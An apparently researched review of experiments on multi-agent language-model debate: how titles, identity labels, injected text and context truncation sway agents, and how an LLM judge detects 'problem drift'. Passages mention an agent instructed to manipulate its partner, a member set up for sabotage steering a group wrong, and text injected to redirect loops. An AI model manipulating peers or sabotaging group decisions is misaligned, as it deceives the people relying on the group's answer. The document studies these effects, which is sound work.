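The reasoning that agents read during debate had a large effect on them. But in roughly half to two thirds of the cases where an agent changed its answer, it already preferred the new answer before it began writing its justification. So if agent C says the cost argument changed its mind, that is weak evidence that it did. A supervisor could learn more by rerunning the turn without the cost argument.

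### Titles, experience and track record

Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, studied authority with ChatEval, a system in which agents discuss which of two pieces of writing is better. One agent was always called "General Public". The other had one of nine titles, which the researchers chose to represent three kinds of power described by the psychologists French and Raven:

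- *Legitimate power* comes from a formal position: Judge, Foreman, Management.
- *Referent power* comes from respect or admiration: Supervisor, Leader, Mentor.
- *Expert power* comes from specialised knowledge: Specialist, Expert, Attorney.

Only the title in the prompt's role description changed, so even the Judge was described as "looking for updates on the investigation".

The General Public agent spoke first, and the two alternated for 12 turns. At intervals, the software prompted each agent separately to score both texts and kept the scores out of the conversation. The researchers measured how often the General Public agent's verdict matched the one its partner gave at turn 2. Agreement usually rose once the partner had spoken.

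| Kind of power | GPT-4o, FairEval | GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | DeepSeek R1, FairEval | DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 1.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Referent | 8.4 | 18.3 | 11.7 | 9.4 |
| Expert | 7.9 | 14.4 | 10.4 | 8.3 |

*Average rise in agreement between turns 1 and 4, in percentage points, calculated from the paper's results for each title. FairEval and Topical-Chat are the two collections of texts.*

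The paper concludes that referent and expert titles have more influence than legitimate ones with both models. Its figures support this for GPT-4o but not for DeepSeek R1, whose agents already agreed between 78 and 93 percent of the time at turn 1, so their agreement could not rise much. Some of the rise in agreement may also have occurred because agents that talk to each other usually converge.

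In a second experiment, the researchers took finished discussions between two General Public agents, changed only the second agent's title and collected the verdicts again. With GPT-4o on FairEval, the second agent's verdict at turn 2 matched the first agent's opening verdict 91.3 percent of the time when both were General Public, but only 54 to 74 percent of the time when the second agent had an authority title. DeepSeek R1 showed a smaller drop on FairEval, from 93.8 percent to between 80 and 87.5 percent, and no consistent drop on Topical-Chat.

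Giving an agent a title therefore seems to make it less willing to go along with its partner. Choi, Kwon and colleagues conclude that authorities keep their positions while ordinary agents adjust. Toxic debaters could win in a similar way, by conceding less. It is less clear that a title makes the same words more persuasive, because the experiment compares the ordinary agent's verdict with the authority's, and the title changes the authority's verdict too.

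Agents with authority titles did not sway ordinary agents when they rated two texts as equal. GPT-4o agents with these titles gave both texts the same score in 12 to 45 percent of cases, depending on the title and the collection. In the free discussions of FairEval texts, the ordinary agent's agreement with the Expert rose from 85.2 to 100 percent by turn 4 when the Expert preferred one text, but fell from 21.1 percent to zero when the Expert declared a tie.

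A description of one agent's experience had a much larger effect in Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. Their simulated clinic passes each case through five agents in a fixed order:

1. Agent 1 adds risk scores to the patient's record.
2. Agent 2 recommends the correct plan, based on clinical guidelines.
3. Agent 3, a senior clinician with strong biases, recommends a wrong plan that seems safe.
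4. Agent 4 checks for allergies, forbidden treatments and dosing errors.
5. Agent 5 writes the final plan.

In ten runs, the prompts for agents 4 and 5 did not mention agent 3's standing, and all ten final plans were correct. The only change in another ten runs was that these prompts described agent 3 as highly experienced, while also noting that authorities may be wrong. All ten of those runs produced wrong final plans.

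Huang and colleagues call the failure deterministic, but ten runs can't establish that. A pipeline that failed 74 percent of the time would still fail all ten runs about one time in twenty. The researchers also restricted agent 4 to procedural checks, which gave it little basis for rejecting a plan just for being the worse choice. The praise for agent 3 was part of the instructions to agents 4 and 5, so they may have taken it as the operator's advice on whom to believe. The prompts were in place before each run began, so this is evidence about fixed instructions.

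A few words about the sender mattered a lot here but little in the experiment by Gong and colleagues. One explanation is that "highly experienced", unlike "teammate", indicates how reliable a message is. *Who Convinced Whom?* supports this explanation. In one test, the researchers described another agent as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. In another, they gave an agent the same text either as another agent's answer or as its own earlier answer.

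| Change of label | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor instead of ordinary person | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Strong track record instead of poor | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.91 |
| Own earlier answer instead of another agent's | 0.75 | 1.09 | 1.30 |

*Increase in the pull of the labelled text, on the same logarithmic scale as $m$.*

A track record influenced all three models more than status did. A professor with a poor record had less influence than an agent with no description. The experiments tested descriptions of debaters, not supervisors, but if the result carries over to instructions, "this reviewer has caught most of our past errors" should work better than an impressive title.

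### What happens when the software hides the author

The last row of the table shows that an agent gives extra weight to text it takes to be its own. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt without changing its label had almost no effect. An instruction that an operator writes into an agent's own past message could therefore influence the agent more than the same instruction from someone else. However, the researchers relabelled whole answers, not single sentences.

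Choi, Zhu and Li tried removing this information altogether. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) defines two measures for cases in which agent $i$ and another agent $j$ gave different answers in the previous round:

$$\text{Conformity} = P(y_{i,t} = y_{j,t-1} \mid y_{i,t-1} \neq y_{j,t-1})$$

$$\text{Obstinacy} = P(y_{i,t} = y_{i,t-1} \mid y_{i,t-1} \neq y_{j,t-1})$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s answer in round $t$. Conformity is the share of disagreements after which the agent adopts the other agent's answer, and obstinacy is the share after which it repeats its own. The two can add up to less than 1 because the agent can switch to a third answer.

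Conformity alone doesn't show that names matter, since an agent may switch because it already half believed the other answer. The paper therefore models an agent as having some belief in each answer and adding to it whenever it sees that answer. Suppose an agent has 3 units of belief in the bridge and 2 in the ferry. It last said "bridge", and the other agent said "ferry". If it adds 1 unit for each statement, it ends with 4 for the bridge and 3 for the ferry, and chooses the ferry 43 percent of the time. If it adds 4 units for the other agent's statement but only 1 for its own, it ends with 4 and 6, and chooses the ferry 60 percent of the time. The paper calls the difference between these two weights identity bias.

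To remove that bias, the software deleted the labels showing which answer was the agent's own. With the labels, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the other agent's answer after 80 percent of disagreements about medical exam questions and kept its own after 19 percent. Without them, the figures were 51 and 49 percent. Deleting the labels reduced the preference for the other agent's answer in 18 of 20 combinations of five models and four question sets.

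Hiding the author also reduced harmful changes of answer more than helpful ones. On the same medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B's rate of abandoning a right answer for another agent's wrong one fell by 64.3 percent, while its rate of correcting its own mistakes fell by only 14.9 percent. Most of the other combinations showed the same tendency. A supervisor worried about agents giving in too easily may do better to delete names from the transcript than to tell the agents to be independent.

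The two papers' results conflict. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, labelling an answer as the agent's own increased its influence on the agent, but in the experiments by Choi, Zhu and Li, agents with labels mostly favoured other agents' answers. Both papers tested Llama 3.1 8B, so a difference between models can't fully explain the conflict. One experiment swaps the labels and forces an immediate answer, while the other deletes them and lets the agent write a full reply. Neither paper shows whether these differences cause the conflict.

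False labels can also have an effect. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the software announced the wrong model identity for some agents. How readily agents adopted one another's votes then depended on the announced identities, not the real ones.

### Can one instructed member move the rest?

A supervisor could also give a private instruction to one agent and rely on it to persuade the others. In the climate debates of *To Manipulate or Not*, one agent had to argue for human causes, natural causes or neither, and its partner had no assigned view. In half of the 480 debates, the first agent also had instructions to manipulate and persuade its partner. After each of the 20 rounds, both agents rated their position from 0 (natural causes) to 6 (human causes).

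The average gap between the two agents narrowed by 0.21 points with the extra instruction and widened by 0.23 without it. Chance could explain the difference ($p = 0.063$), and a gap also narrows when the persuader gives in, which happened often. Agents told to argue for natural causes moved 1.30 points towards the human explanation, from 2.59 to 3.89, while their partners moved only 0.52 points towards the natural one. Even partners of agents arguing for human causes moved 0.26 points towards natural ones, so the side the instructed agent took changed its partner's movement by only about a quarter of a point.

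This doesn't quite prove that telling an agent to persuade is useless. The paper also compares how far the partners moved with and without the instruction, but it averages over debates in which the persuaders argued for opposite sides, so if the instruction made every persuader more effective, much of the improvement could cancel out. The topic was also hard, because the models started out favouring the scientific consensus. The partner's model mattered more than the instruction. GPT-6 Luna hardly moved on average, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite moved 0.63 or 0.93 points towards natural causes, depending on its opponent.

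*Who is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a naming game with no arguments or right answers. In it, 24 agents choose among three meaningless labels such as "fmhja". At each step, the software picks one agent to say a label and another to hear it. The listener adds the label to its memory, which holds the last 20 labels it has heard. The researchers ran eight agents on each of three models from the same family, one strong, one medium and one weak, and started every agent with a memory full of its own model's label.

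In all seven families, the population settled on the strongest model's label more often than on either other label. With only two models and two labels, the stronger model's label won between 67 and 83 percent of the time in the four families tested. By contrast, three models of similar size from different families won 39, 36 and 25 percent of their games, not far from the third each would win by chance.

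Stronger models seem to win because they repeat the majority view in their memory more consistently. If 12 of the 20 labels in memory are the same, one model might say that label 60 percent of the time and another 80 percent. Minegishi and colleagues call this tendency *assertion strength*, $w$, and use it to predict how the share $x_k$ of each label changes:

$$\frac{dx_k}{d\tau} = x_k\Big(w_k x_k - \sum_l w_l x_l^2\Big)$$

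A label spreads when its share multiplied by its model's strength exceeds the average for the population. The estimated strengths of the large, medium and small Gemma 4 models were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. If each label has a third of the population, the products are 1.15, 1.06 and 0.84, and the average is 1.02, so the large model's label grows fastest and the small model's shrinks. In the games, the large model's label won 78 percent of the time. The formula's predictions for each round had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured changes, so chance still had considerable influence.

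Even the strongest model's agents shifted during the game, unlike *committed* members, which never change what they say. Minegishi and colleagues describe committed members as the extreme case of unequal influence. They included none in their own populations, but cite earlier experiments in which a minority of scripted agents overturned a label that the rest had agreed on. A supervisor might copy the effect by telling one agent, preferably the one with the strongest model, to keep repeating a position. However, the evidence comes from experiments with single meaningless words, and in an ordinary discussion the others could ask for reasons. A member set up for sabotage can also use this influence to lead the group to a wrong answer.

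### What if the message comes from a person?

None of these experiments attributed an instruction given during a group's conversation to a human supervisor. The "Supervisor" in ChatEval was another agent with no power over its partner, and the senior clinician was also an agent.

In the closest test, *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions and added a line saying that friends, human experts or other language models had all given a particular answer. That answer was right half the time whichever group was named, so the label carried no information about accuracy.

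The models agreed with a wrong answer on 36.5 percent of reading-comprehension questions when it was attributed to nine experts, and on 16 percent when it was attributed to nine language models. They would have got 10 to 12 percent of the questions wrong anyway, so the effect was large for experts and small for language models. The pattern was similar for questions that required several steps of reasoning (39 percent for experts and 15.5 percent for language models) and for moral judgments (63.9 and 38.7 percent).

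Being human made little difference by itself. Human friends had about as much influence as language models, and when one friend and one language model disagreed, models that changed their answer usually moved towards the language model. When the human was an expert, 81 to 95 percent of changes went towards the human. Models changed only 7 to 13 percent of their answers with an expert and 4 to 10 percent with a friend.

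Unlike an expert's authority, a supervisor's authority is a right to give instructions, not a reason to think the supervisor is correct. Bajaj and Tiganj tested only reported answers in single prompts, without reasons, discussion or orders, so their results do not show how a group would respond to a person in charge. A direct test would give the town's agents the sentence "consider the cost" and vary whether it came under the name of another agent, a moderator or a human supervisor. The type of message would stay the same so that the priority of system messages doesn't affect the result.

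## How long does the effect of an instruction last?

Suppose the town's supervisor asks about cost, and all three agents start discussing it. Twenty messages later, they may have stopped. A long conversation tends to return to patterns typical of its models, and the software may also have cut the supervisor's question from the agents' contexts to save space. The closest experiments either use prompts fixed at the start or inject text into a loop in which a model keeps continuing earlier output, so they don't track the effect of an instruction given to a group midway through its conversation.

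### Patterns typical of each model

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They used system prompts to instruct one agent to support a statement and the other to oppose it. Each pair was either two copies of one model or two different models. The researchers turned each reply into an embedding and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so that differences in manner would stand out.

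Debates between copies of the same model began in much the same place and then separated by model, until each model's final replies occupied their own region. This also happened when neither agent had a side to defend. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like, after the states that a physical system settles into from different starting points.

When two different models debated, each usually ended up somewhere between its own region and its partner's. The measure of this is *partnerward pull*:

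$$\alpha = \frac{(m - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A \rVert^2}$$

Here $s_A$ is the embedding of model A's last reply in a debate with its own copy, $s_B$ is the same for model B, and $m$ is the embedding of A's last reply in a debate with B. A score of 0 means that A moved no closer to B's usual endpoint, $s_B$, and a score of 1 means that it moved the full distance. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ were 10 units apart and A moved 3 units towards $s_B$, the score would be 0.3.

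Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.665, though the latter figure comes from a single pairing, with GPT-4o mini. The scores are also somewhat too high in general, because both A's movement and the line towards B are measured from $s_A$. If $s_A$ is unusual for A by chance, A's return to its normal place in the next debate counts partly as pull. Comparing the distance between the two models' final replies is simpler and avoids this problem. Across 17 pairs, these replies were on average 23.6 percent closer together than in the models' separate debates, so partners influenced each other but remained distinct.

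Some of the movement was visible in the text. Another model scored the replies for habits such as flattery and commenting on the conversation itself. Claude Haiku made such comments the most, scoring 0.331 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the next highest score was 0.116. Other models made more of these comments when they debated Claude Haiku than when they debated copies of themselves. A supervisor who wants a group to stop commenting on its own conversation may therefore have to counteract one member's influence on the others.

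In the debates, the instruction to take a side also lost some of its effect over time, even though it was in the system prompt and stayed in the context. The agents filled in a questionnaire about their stance after each turn. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutrality whichever side they were told to take, and GPT models told to oppose a statement sometimes became more supportive of it, but Grok 4.1 kept an extreme stance throughout. Qian's agents mostly kept their positions under every tone, but they had chosen those positions themselves.

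Older models given no instructions can get stuck repeating themselves. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected Mistral Nemo Base and Llama 2 13B, which were trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Each model read what the other had just written and wrote a continuation of up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words), or just under 40 English words on average. Of 50 conversations, 35 fell into repetition within 25 exchanges. One began with a sentence about train stations at night and ended in a list of local places the speaker liked to go, such as the pharmacy, the post office and the library.

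Openings from novels, news articles and scientific papers all led to such loops, which tended to continue until the end of the conversation. The set-up probably made the loops hard to escape, because once one model repeated a phrase, that phrase made up most of the other model's input.

### Attempts to keep a conversation varied

Newer models can keep using new words while saying much the same thing. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds with no topic or task. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and ran each three times. To measure variety of meaning, they computed the cosine distance between the embeddings of each block of ten rounds and the first block. A distance of 0 means that the embeddings point in the same direction.

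The agents' vocabulary kept growing, but the distance soon levelled off and averaged 0.192 over the last 500 rounds. In a separate comparison on six topics, with equal amounts of text, Reddit discussions averaged 0.507 and conversations among models averaged 0.367. Adjusting for the larger number of people in the Reddit threads reduced this gap only slightly.

The researchers then tried 13 kinds of change, mostly in conversations of 200 rounds. The table lists the changes closest to what a supervisor could do.

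| Change | Distance from the conversation's own start | Distance between separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Telling agents to avoid earlier topics and formats | +0.02 to +0.09, none reliable | −0.05 to 0.00, one reliable |
| Giving each agent a different style of thinking | −0.01 to −0.09, none reliable | −0.08 to −0.20, three reliable |
| Giving each agent a scholar's biography (two models) | −0.03 and −0.07, one reliable | −0.12 and −0.09, one reliable |
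| Assigning brainstorming roles | −0.02 to −0.11, two reliable | −0.06 to −0.22, three reliable |
| Raising the limit on replies from 200 to 1,500 tokens | −0.05 to +0.06, none reliable | −0.02 to −0.20, three reliable |
| Adding unrelated text every 30 rounds (one model) | +0.05, not reliable | −0.02, not reliable |

*Change from the standard set-up, across four models unless stated. Positive numbers mean more variety. "Reliable" means statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.*

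None of these changes reliably increased variety. The instruction to avoid earlier topics and formats was the most promising. It increased the distance from the start in all four models, by as much as 0.09 for GPT-4-mini, which is substantial against a baseline of roughly 0.12. Three runs per model are too few to reliably detect a moderate benefit, so these results don't show that asking for variety is useless.

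The brainstorming roles backfired by this measure. One agent had to open new lines of thought, another to criticise them and a third to keep several going. But the same prompt told all three to discuss research ideas, and a group that stays on its assigned subject will score low on distance from its start. The low score may therefore be partly due to the agents following the instruction, which would be a success for a supervisor who wants the group to stay on its subject.

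Changes beyond the prompt didn't prevent the loss of variety either. Very random word choice greatly increased vocabulary but produced broken sentences, and removing the agents' long-term memory reduced variety. Mixing models from different developers didn't help. Training a model to produce more varied text made separate conversations differ more, but mainly because each filled up with its own kind of nonsense. Group pressure alone doesn't explain the loss of variety, because a single model reading its own output levelled off in a similar way.

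Of the changes in the table, only the unrelated text was introduced during the conversation. It shifted the discussion for a while, but the agents then returned to their narrow range. The software added the text to the agents' prompts without saving it in their memory, so they may have returned because the text was no longer there.

### How much injected text changes the ending

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) measured more directly how much text it takes to redirect a conversation and whether the change lasts. The main experiments ran OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in a loop of 30 steps. At each step, the model continued a text, and the software added the model's output to that text. At step 15, the software injected between 5 and 3,000 tokens, depending on the experiment. The injected text usually came from a late stage of another loop, so it read like a plausible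 continuation of a different conversation.

To compare endings, Kaplanski turned the last 4,000 characters of each text into an embedding and sorted the embeddings into 12 clusters of similar texts. Each injected run had a twin that started from the same opening but received no injection. This design allows three outcomes to be separated:

- A *different ending* means that the injected run finishes in a different cluster from its twin.
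- A *different ending beyond chance* is the share of injected runs with a different ending, minus the share of untouched pairs that also finish in different clusters.
- A *lasting departure* means that the run changes cluster immediately after the injection and is still away from its old cluster at the end. Under a stricter definition, it must also still be in the cluster it first moved to.

| Injected tokens | Different ending | Beyond chance | Lasting departure, strict definition |
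|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 points | 7.0% |
| 120 | 63.0% | 28.3 points | 9.0% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 16.0% |

*Continuation loops that kept only the latest 12,000 characters, with 200 runs per dose.*

At 400 tokens, 67.0 percent of injected runs ended differently from their twins. But 34.7 percent of untouched pairs also ended differently, because the model samples its words partly at random. The effect of the injection is therefore the difference, 32.3 percentage points. If a supervisor saw one injected run and one untouched run end differently, chance would be about as likely a cause as the injection.

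The same subtraction changes the meaning of Kaplanski's estimate that about 40 tokens, or 30 words, are enough to give half of the runs a different ending. More than a third of the runs would have ended differently without the injection, so the system is less sensitive than the estimate suggests. At 50 tokens, the injection accounts for only 16.3 percentage points.

The injected text also had to be on topic to have an effect. When the injected paragraphs were off-topic and written in the style of an encyclopedia, 22 to 26 percent of runs ended differently, no more than expected by chance. Unrelated text also had a weak effect in the experiment by Kong and colleagues.

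Most of the changes didn't last. At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster at the injection. By the end, 32 were still in the new cluster, 13 had returned to the old one and 24 had moved to another. The strict definition counts only the 32 that stayed, or 16 percent of all runs. The looser one also counts the 24 that moved again, which makes 28 percent. Elsewhere the paper gives the looser figure as about 36 percent, which can't come from the same sorting, because only 34.5 percent of the runs changed cluster at the injection. The strict figure also depends a good deal on how the texts are sorted. It was 10 percent with four clusters and 39.5 percent with a method that sets the number of clusters automatically.

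### What happens when the software drops old text

The loops in the table kept only the latest 12,000 characters. Kaplanski repeated the experiment with loops that kept everything, and more of the changes lasted. By the looser definition, half of the runs made a lasting departure at about 400 tokens, and 75 to 80 percent did at 1,500. By the strict definition, the share reached 51 percent at 1,500 tokens, then fell to 32 percent at 2,000 and rose to 41 percent at 3,000. The dip largely disappeared when Kaplanski ran the loops for another 50 steps, so it seems to have been mostly temporary.

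Once text drops out of a model's context, it can influence the model only through the replies it has already shaped. Kaplanski argues that in the loops that discard older text, the injected text drops out within 10 to 15 steps and the model returns to its usual pattern. In the loops that keep all the text, the injection is still in context at the end.

This explanation is plausible, but the paper's numbers leave the timing uncertain. If a text has about 10,000 characters by step 15, each step adds nearly 700. The remaining steps would then add fewer than 10,000, which is too few to push a 400-token injection out of a 12,000-character window. Elsewhere the paper gives an output length of 1,000 characters, which would be enough.

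The two memory rules also differ less in a direct comparison than in the headline figures, because Kaplanski tested the forgetful loops only up to 400 tokens. With an injection of that size, keeping everything raised the looser measure from about 36 to about 50 percent, by the paper's figures. The 75 to 80 percent at 1,500 tokens reflects a larger injection as well as a longer memory. It also isn't adjusted for chance, and some runs would have moved to another cluster by the end without any injection. Nearly every run appeared to change cluster at first because 1,500 tokens is about 6,000 characters, so the 4,000 characters classified immediately after the injection were all injected text.

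Another test gives more direct evidence that storing the injected text matters. The model read the injected text for one step, but the software saved only the model's own output. In loops that accumulate text, this changed the ending 14 to 34 percentage points less often than storing the injection did. This setup resembles a system message that is removed from the input after one turn.

Kaplanski also tested loops that keep only the latest output. An injection in these loops changed nearly every ending, but only because it replaced the whole text. When the model read the injection and the software kept the model's output rather than the injection itself, 12 to 32 percent of endings changed. Software that replaces a long transcript with a summary is somewhat similar. An instruction that the summary leaves out is lost, however recent it was, and a mistake that gets into the summary can displace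 everything else.

### Loops that resemble a conversation

In another set of loops, GPT-4o mini played both a curious user and a helpful agent, and Kaplanski injected off-topic text of various lengths. With just 5 tokens, 62 percent of runs ended differently. The share was 70 percent with 20 tokens, 76 percent with 80, 66 percent with 200 and 58 percent with 400.

These figures are weak evidence that the injected text had any effect, so they don't establish that conversations are much easier to redirect than continued text. The apparent effect didn't grow with the dose, and it came from text that had no detectable effect in the continuation loops. A high rate of chance differences would produce the same pattern. The 34.7 percent from the continuation loops can't be subtracted here, because two speakers asking and answering questions may diverge more often even without injected text.

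Even in the loops that came closest to a group conversation, one model supplied both voices, and the continuation loops had only one voice. GPT-4o mini is small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the only other model Kaplanski tested, GPT-4.1 nano, comes from the same developer. Most importantly, the injected text was not a command. A model may treat "consider the cost" from an operator very differently from a stray passage, and following the command might not move the text into another cluster. The loops are better evidence about chance and memory than about how many words a supervisor needs to steer a conversation.

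### Repeating or pinning an instruction

None of these experiments compared an instruction given once with the same instruction repeated, so the advice that follows is inference.

A supervisor first needs to know how soon the software will drop the instruction from the agents' context. If the town's agents each write 1,000 characters per round and the software keeps only the latest 12,000 characters, it will drop "consider the cost" after four rounds. Repeating the instruction every three rounds would keep a copy in every agent's context. If the software kept more text, reminders could be less frequent, as in Anthropic's example of a mode that repeats its one-line reminder after ten user turns.

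The software could instead *pin* the instruction, which means keeping it in a part of the context that is never cut, such as the system prompt. This prevents forgetting, but the models may still return to their habits. The debaters in Ko and Geiping's experiment had their assigned sides in the system prompt, and many still drifted towards neutrality. Pinning is also a poor choice for a temporary instruction, because someone has to remember to remove it.

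Repeating an instruction may have less effect than adding something new. In the full-history loops, Kaplanski compared long injections of one repeated passage with equally long injections of different passages. By the looser definition, the repeated passage produced lasting departures in 54 to 58 percent of runs, and the different passages did so in 74 to 79 percent. Each injection arrived all at once, so this is only indirect evidence about reminders spread over a conversation. Still, telling a group that "the ferry company has raised its price" will probably revive a discussion of cost better than telling it to "consider the cost" for the fourth time.

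It may help even more to have the agents write the point down themselves. If the supervisor asks for a running budget in every proposal, each reply puts the budget back into the transcript, so the request still has an effect after the software drops it. A bad instruction would persist in the same way. Kaplanski notes that a loop that drops old messages is harder to redirect permanently with a single injected instruction, but also harder to correct once it has gone wrong.

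## When should a supervisor step in, and can a language model decide?

A supervisor watching a debate has to judge whether the agents are still improving their answer or have started making it worse. A sudden change of answer, like those at the fault points in Liu and colleagues' clinic, is a poor sign of trouble because it may be a correction.

Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, studied the changes that make answers worse, which they call *problem drift*. Three Llama 3.1 70B agents with different expert roles discussed tasks from ten datasets for seven turns. In each turn, every agent wrote one message and the group then voted on a solution, so the researchers could score an answer after every turn. The agents nearly always first agreed within two turns, but the software continued the discussion.

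### How often debates get worse

The measure of drift compares each turn's answer with the previous one:

$$\text{FOCUS}_r = M(\hat{y}^{(r)}, y) - M(\hat{y}^{(r-1)}, y)$$

Here $\hat{y}^{(r)}$ is the group's answer after turn $r$, $y$ is the correct answer, and $M$ is a score from 0 to 1. Adding up the changes over a debate gives the last score minus the first, because the intermediate scores cancel. If this total is negative, the debate has drifted. Drift therefore includes both a multiple-choice answer that goes from right to wrong (a total of −1) and a translation whose score slips from 0.95 to 0.93 (a total of −0.02).

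| Task | Better after seven turns | Worse after seven turns | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing (ETPC) | 26.5% | 69.5% | – | – |
| Summarising (XSum) | 37.9% | 54.1% | – | – |
| Translation (WMT19) | 13.2% | 69.9% | – | – |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 6.1% | 11.8% | – | – |
| Multi-step reasoning (StrategyQA) | 3.7% | 5.8% | 7% | 17% |
| Filling in a blank (WinoGrande) | 6.8% | 8.6% | 12% | 24% |
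| Algebra (AQUA-RAT) | 3.8% | 4.7% | 6% | 15% |
| Everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 11% | 21% |
| Hard science (GPQA) | 8.1% | 8.7% | 21% | 14% |
| Hard general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 4.0% | 8.7% | 14% | 10% |

*Comparison with the answer after turn one. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts and apply only to multiple-choice questions.*

On every dataset, more debates got worse than got better. But on four of the six multiple-choice sets, the agents corrected a larger share of their wrong answers than they lost of their right ones. Accuracy still fell on those sets because most answers were right to begin with, so the smaller share lost was a larger number of answers. On the other two sets, which were the hardest, the agents were more likely to lose a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

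The high figures for writing tasks partly reflect trivial edits. Agents translating a German sentence argued at length for replacing "statement" with "assertion". The reference translation uses "statement", so the replacement lowers the score, though few readers would mind it.

Some debates that drifted, or got worse, later recovered. The share that recovered ranged from 8.5 percent in translation to 45.4 percent on ETHICS.

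Problem drift is measured only by whether the answer gets worse, although the name suggests that agents wander off the subject. The researchers also measured how far the messages moved from the wording of the task, and found almost no correlation between the two measures (0.024). A supervisor therefore can't detect drift just by checking that the agents are still on topic.

Other experiments found that debate can reduce accuracy. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, groups of mixed ability often got worse over the rounds, even when stronger agents were in the majority. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Ministral-3-8B's accuracy on hard arithmetic fell from 27.7 to 18.3 percent between the first and second rounds, then recovered to 20.7 percent. The paper examined 100 questions that Ministral got right by correcting itself but wrong by debating. In 96 of them, at least one agent had the right answer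 in the first round of debate.

### What goes wrong in a drifting debate

Eight experts in language processing read 170 excerpts from drifting debates and chose one or more labels for each.

| Problem | Excerpts |
|---|---|
| Lack of progress, such as repetition | 60 |
| Poor feedback, such as excessive criticism or agreement | 45 |
| Lack of clarity, such as overanalysis | 43 |
| Failure to follow the task | 35 |
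| Gaps in knowledge | 28 |
| Errors of logic | 28 |
| Poor engagement with the others | 25 |
| Language errors | 23 |

The experts labelled what accompanied the drift, which may not be what caused it. For example, repetition can't lower a score unless the answer also changes. Becker and colleagues suggest that agents with nothing left to add start making small, harmful edits. Only one expert read each excerpt, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed. In 29 excerpts, the expert chose "none of these", a label that also covered debates that hadn't really drifted.

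One debate shows how a bad argument can spread. The agents had to complete a sentence saying that Jan dusted the dresser more often than the fan because the dresser or the fan was easier to reach. They first chose "dresser", the correct answer. Then an agent playing a household manager pointed out that the fan was *harder* to reach and proposed "fan". That answer fits only if the sentence is reworded, but the other two agents adopted it in the next turn.

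### Detecting drift and trying to repair it

A supervisor doesn't have the correct answer, so the researchers used a model as a judge. The judge reads the task, the previous turn's answer and the current one, and picks the better answer. If it picks the earlier one, the software treats the debate as drifting. The judge is the same model as the agents.

The software can then respond in two ways. It can have a fourth agent write a feedback message at the end of the turn. This agent's prompt contains a statement that the discussion is going badly, the list of problems in the table above and a request for concise advice, which the debaters read before they continue. Or the software can delete the turn and have the agents try once more, in the hope that the new turn happens to be better.

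With no intervention, 36 of 373 debates on MMLU-Pro drifted and did not recover. Feedback reduced that number by 30.6 percent, to 25, and regenerating the turn reduced it to about 28. The paper concludes that feedback works better than regeneration, but the difference is only about three debates. Feedback did add less computing time, about 9 percent compared with 17 percent for regeneration.

The effect on accuracy is less encouraging.

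| Agents and decision method | No remedy | Feedback | Regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, voting | 60.3 → 55.7 | 63.3 → 60.1 | 59.0 → 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, editing a shared draft | 59.7 → 57.5 | 60.8 → 56.7 | 61.2 → 57.8 |
| Qwen2 7B, voting | 42.9 → 39.2 | 40.2 → 39.4 | 42.3 → 38.1 |
| Qwen2 7B, editing a shared draft | 43.6 → 41.2 | 41.9 → 39.5 | 39.7 → 35.7 |

*Percentage of MMLU-Pro questions answered correctly after turn one and after turn seven.*

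The paper reports that feedback improved accuracy by up to 3.6 percent for weaker agents. This figure appears to come from the Qwen2 agents that voted. The paper reports that their accuracy fell by 3.7 points without feedback and 0.1 with it, although the second decline is 0.8 points when calculated from the paper's own accuracy scores. The two sets of debates ended almost level, at 39.2 and 39.4 percent. The fall was smaller with feedback mainly because those debates started at a lower accuracy, before feedback could have had an effect. When Llama agents edited a shared draft, accuracy fell more with feedback than without it.

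In all twelve conditions, answers were more accurate after one turn than after seven. For these questions, ending the debate early would have been simpler than repairing it.

Detection errors help explain why the remedies achieved so little. The judge caught 50 percent of the drifting turns and raised a false alarm on 8 percent of the others, but only 11 percent of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that roughly 2 percent of turns drifted. In 1,000 turns, the judge would catch about 10 of the 20 that drifted and raise false alarms on about 78 of the other 980.

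After each false alarm, the feedback agent is told that a healthy discussion is going badly, and it advises the debaters on fixing problems they may not have. If feedback repaired 30 percent of the drifting turns it reached, it would save three answers in this example. It would do more harm than good if it spoiled more than three of the 78 healthy discussions, or about 4 percent.

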